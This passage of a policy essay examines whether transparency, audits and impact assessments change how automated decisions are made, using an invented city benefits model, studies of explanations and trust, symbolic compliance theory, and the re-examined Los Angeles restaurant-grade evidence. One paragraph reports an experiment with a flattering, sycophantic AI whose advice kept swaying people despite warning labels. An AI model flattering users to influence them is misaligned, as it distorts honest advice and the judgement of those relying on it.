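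Published information may still affect people who never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that just believing an explanation is available can make people feel they understand an algorithm. People may then rely on the algorithm without good reason. If the city's letter linked to a page about the model, some claimants might feel better informed without opening the page.

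### When information lowers trust

More information often makes people feel better informed. In *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) randomly varied how much they told people about an automated loan decision. The amount affected whether people thought the explanation was adequate, and those who did also tended to find the system more trustworthy.

Other studies have found the opposite. Henning and Langenbach cite work by René Kizilcec in which explanations that were too long or complicated reduced trust. Schoeffer and colleagues mention a study in which some people thought an algorithm less fair once they understood it, because it used a definition of fairness that differed from their own. One participant in the British research rated their trust in the hiring algorithm at 2 out of 10 at first, and at 1 after weeks of discussion.

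Whether this is a bad result depends on the system. Schoeffer and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employers might withhold some information about automated job interviews to avoid upsetting applicants. This could help an employer's reputation, but it might also keep applicants from learning that they have a good reason to object. Claimants in group B would be right to trust the system less after seeing the city's figures.

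Even when a warning lowers trust, people may not act differently. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter them. Labelling the system only as AI had no measurable effect. Labels warning of flattery lowered trust by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, a small effect, but did little to stop the system's advice from swaying people.

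### Imaginary decisions and stated attitudes

If researchers had only asked people how much they trusted the flattering system, the warnings would have appeared to work. Much of the research on public attitudes to AI has this limitation. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications and found that nearly 60 per cent relied on surveys. Another 12.4 per cent used survey experiments, which randomly vary what people read before they answer.

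Imaginary cases let researchers change one sentence in a letter and keep everything else the same. A real city could hardly send a reason that explains nothing to half the people whose payments it had stopped, and the law might not allow it. Imaginary cases are also cheap enough to study thousands of people, which helps researchers detect small effects.

But the decisions in these studies do not affect whether participants can pay their rent. Participants give their ratings right after reading a short description, so the results do not show how they would feel after six weeks without a payment. Some claimants also know that the decision is wrong, and the older research on trials suggests that proper procedure may not reassure them.

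The effect on appeals is also uncertain. A clear reason for a decision could discourage people from appealing by making the decision seem fair, or encourage them by showing them what to dispute. Fairness ratings don't show which effect occurs. The Dutch police experiments measured whether people followed the tool's recommendation, but the tool was a mock-up and the participants hadn't lost any money.

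### Is higher trust good if the system has not improved?

Increasing trust can be useful when people trust a good system too little. Henning and Langenbach point out that the public may refuse to cooperate with an automated procedure that is more accurate than the human one it replaced, or officials may avoid adopting it because they expect distrust. They also mention the view that governments should use procedures the public considers fair for their own sake, whatever the effect on compliance. That view is less convincing when an empty sentence made the procedure seem fair.

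In the invented city, 40 per cent of the stopped payments were wrong, so more trust could do harm. Suppose a more courteous letter reduced the share of wronged claimants who appeal from 10 to 8 per cent. If 90 per cent of those who appealed still won, the city would restore about 29 payments instead of 36. Claimants might say in a survey that they were happier with the city, although seven more households would be wrongly left without their benefit.

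A better aim is for people to trust accurate systems more than inaccurate ones. Suppose researchers tested different reasons on two benefit systems, one accurate and one not, and people rated their trust from 1 to 7:

| Reason given (invented ratings) | Accurate system | Inaccurate system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| **Empty** | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| **One that people can check** | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

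The empty reason has the highest average, but only the last one helps people tell the two systems apart. Most of the experiments described so far did not vary how good the system was, so they could not have detected this benefit.

Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, did vary whether the decisions were correct. The study, published by Britain's financial regulator, asked 8,860 adults to judge five imaginary credit decisions, two correct and three wrong. Participants earned money for each correct answer. The basic explanation listed the data available to the algorithm, where it came from and how the applicant compared with past applicants. The fullest explanation covered only the data the algorithm had considered, but added how important each item was and the exact rule the algorithm used.

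| | With the basic explanation | Change with the fullest explanation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct approval | 96% | 0 |
| Accepted a correct refusal | 94% | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal based on wrong data | 92% | 0 |
| Challenged a refusal that relied too much on one fact | 77% | −18 |
| Challenged a refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −20 |
| **Correct judgements overall** | 82% | −7 |
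| **Felt confident about challenging a wrong decision** | 72% | +4 |

The fullest explanation made people more confident but worse at judging the algorithm's decisions. In one case, the algorithm had refused an applicant because of past debt collection, ignoring an income of £180,000. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the rule may have checked whether the algorithm had followed it, instead of asking whether the rule made sense. The extra text may also have made mistakes harder to notice.

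Part of the result may come from the study's design. The basic explanation listed facts the algorithm had ignored, such as a high income. The other explanations left these facts out, although everyone could see them in the applicant's profile. This difference does not explain the effect of the rule, because another group saw the same explanation without the rule. Adding the rule reduced correct challenges to wrong decisions by 2 to 12 percentage points.

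Two of the fuller explanations, neither of which included the exact rule, made people about 2 percentage points better at noticing wrong data. An explanation like this could help the claimant whose landlord's figure was out of date. It would be less useful to claimants in group B if the problem was that the model had learned to treat their claims as suspicious.

Relevant experience does not always help. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations of predictive policing software on retired police officers and members of the public. An explanation that combined text and pictures increased the retired officers' trust in the software but did not improve their decisions. No form of explanation gave either group an appropriate level of trust.

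Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found in *'Just like I thought'* that explanations had no effect on Dutch police officers' trust in AI recommendations. The officers followed recommendations that agreed with their own judgement. This could protect people from a bad recommendation, but it could also reinforce an officer's mistake. For example, a city officer who already suspected a claimant might treat the words "rent mismatch" as confirmation.

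Belton and colleagues recommend testing explanations by what people do with them as well as by how they feel. Before sending out a new letter, the city could give volunteers sample claims and letters, some with an outdated rent or an unreasonable rule, and count how often the volunteers challenged the wrong decisions and accepted the right ones.

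## Why might a procedure be followed and change nothing?

A city could assess its model, publish a model card, hire an auditor and improve its letters, while its officer kept wrongly stopping 400 payments a year. Sociologists call this symbolic compliance, which means doing what a rule visibly requires without changing the underlying conduct. It can happen without bad faith. AI rules are too new for us to know how common it is, but employment, food safety, privacy and environmental law have used similar procedures for decades.

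### How organisations come to define compliance

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the idea by studying American employment law. According to the academic podcast Talking About Organizations (*Organizations and Law*), the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what complying meant. They adopted measures they could point to, such as written policies and grievance procedures. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) found that these measures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and later in the courts, so employers helped to decide what the law meant.

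*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the Act's first 35 years. Employers were much more likely to win when judges treated such measures as a sign of fair treatment without examining whether they worked. Some of those employers may have treated people fairly, so the association does not prove the judges decided wrongly.

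Suppose a law required the city to provide "appropriate human oversight" of its model. The city could write an oversight policy, train its officers and have them sign every decision. If a court later asked only for the policy, the training record and the signature, an officer's two-minute check would pass even if the officer had not seen the tenancy agreement.

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identifies three things that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants who interpret the law for organisations. AI regulation often has all three. A legal limit on the share of payments stopped in error, out of all stopped payments, would leave the city less room for interpretation, though someone would have to measure that share honestly.

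*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that compliance designed by managers does not always harm equality at work. A company might set up a grievance procedure mainly to impress judges, but still do some good by appointing someone who takes complaints seriously.

### When auditors check the paperwork

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described a related problem in *The Audit Society* (1997), after audits had spread rapidly through British hospitals, universities and local government. Auditors cannot watch every operation or benefit decision, so they often examine an organisation's own system of control instead. They check whether there is a policy, whether a manager signs off decisions and whether the records are complete. The organisation then learns to produce records that are easy to audit.

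Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In "decoupling", a separate unit satisfies the auditors while everyone else works as before. In "colonisation", the audit makes the work worse. For example, the city's officers might spend so long writing reasons for the log that they stop phoning landlords.

Power explains how audits can fail but does not measure how often they do. An auditor can avoid the problem by rechecking a random sample of the city's stopped payments, even when the paperwork is complete.

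### What can a half-hearted assessment teach?

The legal scholar Andrew Selbst accepts much of this criticism but still sees a use for impact assessments. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) distinguishes two goals: to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and to create a record of what they decided and why, so that regulators and the public can learn from it.

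Companies would have to assess the systems they build, and they tend to reinterpret social duties as questions of cost, reputation and legal risk. Selbst therefore expects assessments to improve design only in organisations that feel a social obligation, but thinks the information they produce could make them worthwhile whatever the companies' motives. Regulators often do not know which design decisions cause which harms, and without that knowledge their rules would be partly guesswork.

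Regulators can learn from impact assessments even if not every agency complies fully. Suppose 50 cities assessed similar models for handling benefit claims, and 40 filed bland, copied answers. If the other 10 explained that their training data came from neighbourhoods where inspectors had focused their work, a regulator would have found a common fault. It could then require every city to test its model on a random sample of claims. This works only if the form includes open questions. A multiple-choice form like Canada's can show who collected the data, but not why the department chose that data.

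Companies might learn too. Employers copied grievance procedures from each other, and developers might copy a respected competitor's way of testing for bias, but they could just as easily copy the boilerplate in its documentation.

Selbst's argument has a weakness, because symbolic compliance can spoil the information as well as the design. Companies that expect critics to read their assessments may write vaguely, and regulators may not act on what they learn. Selbst does not think assessments would be enough on their own. He acknowledges that some uses, such as facial recognition, may need stronger rules immediately, and that reformers with only one chance to pass a law might waste it on a weak one.

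### Restaurant hygiene grades

For years, the best-known evidence that disclosure works came from restaurants in Los Angeles County. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens. Two months later, the county began issuing a grade after each hygiene inspection for restaurants to display in their windows.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' hygiene inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent after letter grades were introduced. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5 per cent more revenue than a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more lenient, so Jin and Leslie also looked at hospital admissions. They estimated that the grades had reduced admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent.

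Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness result in 61 per cent of the debates it identified. Ho and colleagues had relied on the result themselves when designing a trial of grades in Seattle. They reproduced it for the original period, 1995 to 1999, and then collected data for many more years.

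The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state just before Los Angeles introduced grades. Its main source appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. As the outbreak faded, illness fell throughout the region, including in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades:

| Salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
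|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Los Angeles** (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| **Orange County** (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

In 1998 the rate fell by about 20 per cent in Los Angeles and 41 per cent in Orange County. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, and the north had largely escaped the outbreak. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, they found a similar "effect" there, although none had changed its grading policy.

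The original model had a second flaw. It used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as an extra comparison, but assumed that outside Los Angeles they followed the same trend as food-borne illness. They did not:

| Change in hospital admissions after 1998 began | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California |
|---|---|---|
| **Food-borne illness** | −17% | −17% |
| **Other digestive disorders** | +8% | +9% |

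The changes in the two areas were almost identical, so the grades had no visible effect. But the original model replaced both figures for the rest of Southern California with a single average, a fall of about 5 per cent. This made food-borne illness in Los Angeles seem to have fallen unusually fast and other disorders seem to have risen unusually fast. Together, these two errors produced an apparent reduction of about 24 per cent, which disappeared when Ho and colleagues gave each kind of illness its own trend.

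Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result in a reply, also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that illness in Los Angeles still fell significantly compared with central and northern California, but not compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest the grades may have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues found no significant sign of such spillovers, and the outbreak is a simpler explanation.

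Nobody in this exchange overturned the findings on scores and revenue, so restaurants may well have responded to the grades, but it is less clear that their food became safer. Ho's *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found serious problems in how grading worked. Grades became inflated in San Diego and inspectors scored inconsistently in New York, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

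Later evidence from San Francisco suggests that how a score is presented matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that showing hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent, compared with higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced them by a further 9 per cent, and also made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning. Customers saw the scores and warnings while choosing where to eat. Because a second warning depended on another inspection, this study does not show whether fewer people fell ill either.

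### Two agencies under one privacy law

Since 2002, American federal agencies have had to assess privacy effects before building or buying systems that handle personal information. In 2008 the legal scholars Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan compared how two agencies did this. The State Department planned to put radio-readable chips in passports, and the Department of Homeland Security planned to put them in foreign visitors' entry forms.

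The State Department said little in its brief published assessment about the risk of strangers secretly reading the chips, while Homeland Security examined the privacy risks of its chips much more fully. Both agencies were following the same law, so Bamberger and Mulligan looked for the explanation within the agencies. Congress had required Homeland Security to have a chief privacy officer, who had expert staff. The visitor programme also had its own privacy specialist, who could raise problems while colleagues were still making decisions, and an outside advisory committee questioned the department's work. The State Department had much less of this expertise and scrutiny.

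The State Department eventually improved its passport. In 2005 it invited public comments and received more than 2,300, nearly all hostile. It then added shielding to the cover and an electronic lock that opens only after a machine has scanned the printed page. Outside pressure probably did more to improve the passport than the formal assessment had.

Homeland Security dropped its chips in 2007 mainly because the equipment at the border often failed to detect them, so the decision cannot be credited to the fuller assessment. Two agencies are also too few to show which of their many differences mattered most.

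### Environmental impact assessments

Environmental assessments have the longest record of any impact assessments, because the United States has required them since 1969. An agency must consider alternatives to its project, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the agency does not have to choose the least harmful one. In *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021) conclude from the history of such rules that assessing an impact does not necessarily mean addressing the harm. They cite research suggesting that environmental assessments have sometimes made it easier for development projects to go ahead.

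In a 2007 review of the international evidence, Stephen Jay and colleagues found that environmental assessments had a fairly weak influence on planning decisions. When assessments did have an effect, they more often changed a project than stopped it.

Studies of finished assessments may miss some of the benefit of requiring them. The legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen points out that an American agency can avoid writing a full environmental statement if it shows that its project will have no significant effect. An agency may therefore add safeguards early to escape the long procedure, and no full statement will record the change. The same incentive could work for AI if a developer could avoid a long assessment by, for example, preventing a model from stopping payments. But someone would have to check that the safeguard was real.

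The environmental impact statements that federal agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality. Not all of that time was due to the assessment, because a project may also be waiting for money or other permits. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2014 that the Department of Energy had paid contractors a median of $1.4 million and an average of $6.6 million per statement. The office found little government-wide information on costs or benefits. In 2023 Congress set a general limit of two years and 150 pages.

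### What might make a procedure work?

These cases suggest five conditions that could make a procedure more likely to change conduct. The cases are few and come from other fields, so the conditions are only hypotheses for AI. The last column gives a way to test each one.

| Condition | Example | Possible test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A reader who can act** | A customer chooses another restaurant | Give some cities a model's error rates before they sign a contract, and others afterwards |
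| **Comparable information** | Every restaurant receives a grade on the same scale | Have some vendors report the same test, and see whether buyers choose more accurate models |
| **Expertise inside** | Homeland Security's privacy staff join decisions early | Give some departments a specialist with a say in purchases |
| **Challenge from outside** | The public objects to the passport chips | Invite comments on some assessments before launch |
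| **A sanction** | A court can hold up a project with a poor environmental statement | Vary how likely a poor assessment is to delay a launch |

In each test, researchers would need to count wrongful decisions as well as completed forms, or they might repeat the mistake of treating a hygiene score as a measure of health.

Some of the conditions may conflict. Comparable information requires fixed questions, but fixed questions can miss harms that nobody has thought of yet. A heavy sanction may make companies take an assessment seriously, or it may make them ask lawyers to remove anything useful from it. The first condition is also harder to meet for public services than for restaurants, because claimants cannot go elsewhere. The readers who can act are the council, a regulator or a tribunal.

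### What do the procedures cost?

A procedure that changes nothing still costs money. New York City set aside $3.2 million to introduce restaurant grades, increasing its food safety budget by about 19 per cent, according to Ho and colleagues. Most figures for AI are forecasts. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that making a high-risk system comply with its proposed AI Act would add €6,000 to €7,000 to a development cost of about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A study for the Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system might pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up. A small company may have to recover that cost from a single product, whereas a large one can spread it over many.

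Small public bodies have the same problem. Suppose an assessment and audit cost the invented city 60,000 a year. That is 1.50 per claim for its 40,000 claims, but a town with 400 claims would pay 150 per claim. If the procedures prevented 40 of the city's 400 wrongful stops, the city would pay 1,500 for each stop prevented, or about two months' rent for the household in claim 20417. That may well be worth paying to avoid an eviction. If the procedures prevented none, the city could have spent the money on another officer.

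Delay can also hurt the people a procedure is supposed to protect. If a new version of the model would halve wrongful stops, a six-month review would leave about 100 more households wrongly without their benefit. The city cannot know that the new version is better without testing it, but it could start with a small trial instead of waiting for a full report.

Developers often object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. That concern is reasonable for a model's code, but much less so for its error rates. Secrecy can also prevent buyers from checking what they have bought. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes an AI company whose contract would have prohibited any "test or review" of its product by a leading law school. The school had the clause removed in last-minute negotiations. A small city without specialist AI lawyers might not have noticed it.

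Disclosure can also help people game a system. If the city published its exact threshold and the weight of each fact, a dishonest claimant could adjust a claim to avoid a flag. The city could instead give the full rules to an auditor, publish the error rates, and tell each claimant which facts counted in their own case. Organisations game disclosure too. Ho and colleagues cite research which found that public report cards for heart surgery left society worse off because of how hospitals selected patients. A city that had to publish the share of its flags that were correct might flag only the most obvious cases and miss more of the others.

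The best way to limit these burdens is to reserve the heaviest duties for the systems that can do the most harm. The Council on Environmental Quality estimates that about 95 per cent of American environmental reviews already take a short route for routine projects. Federal rules on AI are similar. Since April 2025, agencies have had to test "high-impact" systems before use, assess their effects, have someone independent within the agency review the assessment, and monitor the results. In 2024, under earlier categories, agencies labelled just over a tenth of their 1,700 AI uses as affecting rights or safety, so most uses would probably avoid these duties.

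Scaling duties to risk, as Canada's scoring system does, gives organisations a reason to understate the risk. A threshold based on facts that outsiders can check, such as whether a system can lead to someone losing their income, would be harder to manipulate than one based on the department's own predictions. The town with 400 claims would still cross that threshold, but it could share the cost of assessing the model with other towns and pay on its own only for testing the model on its claimants.
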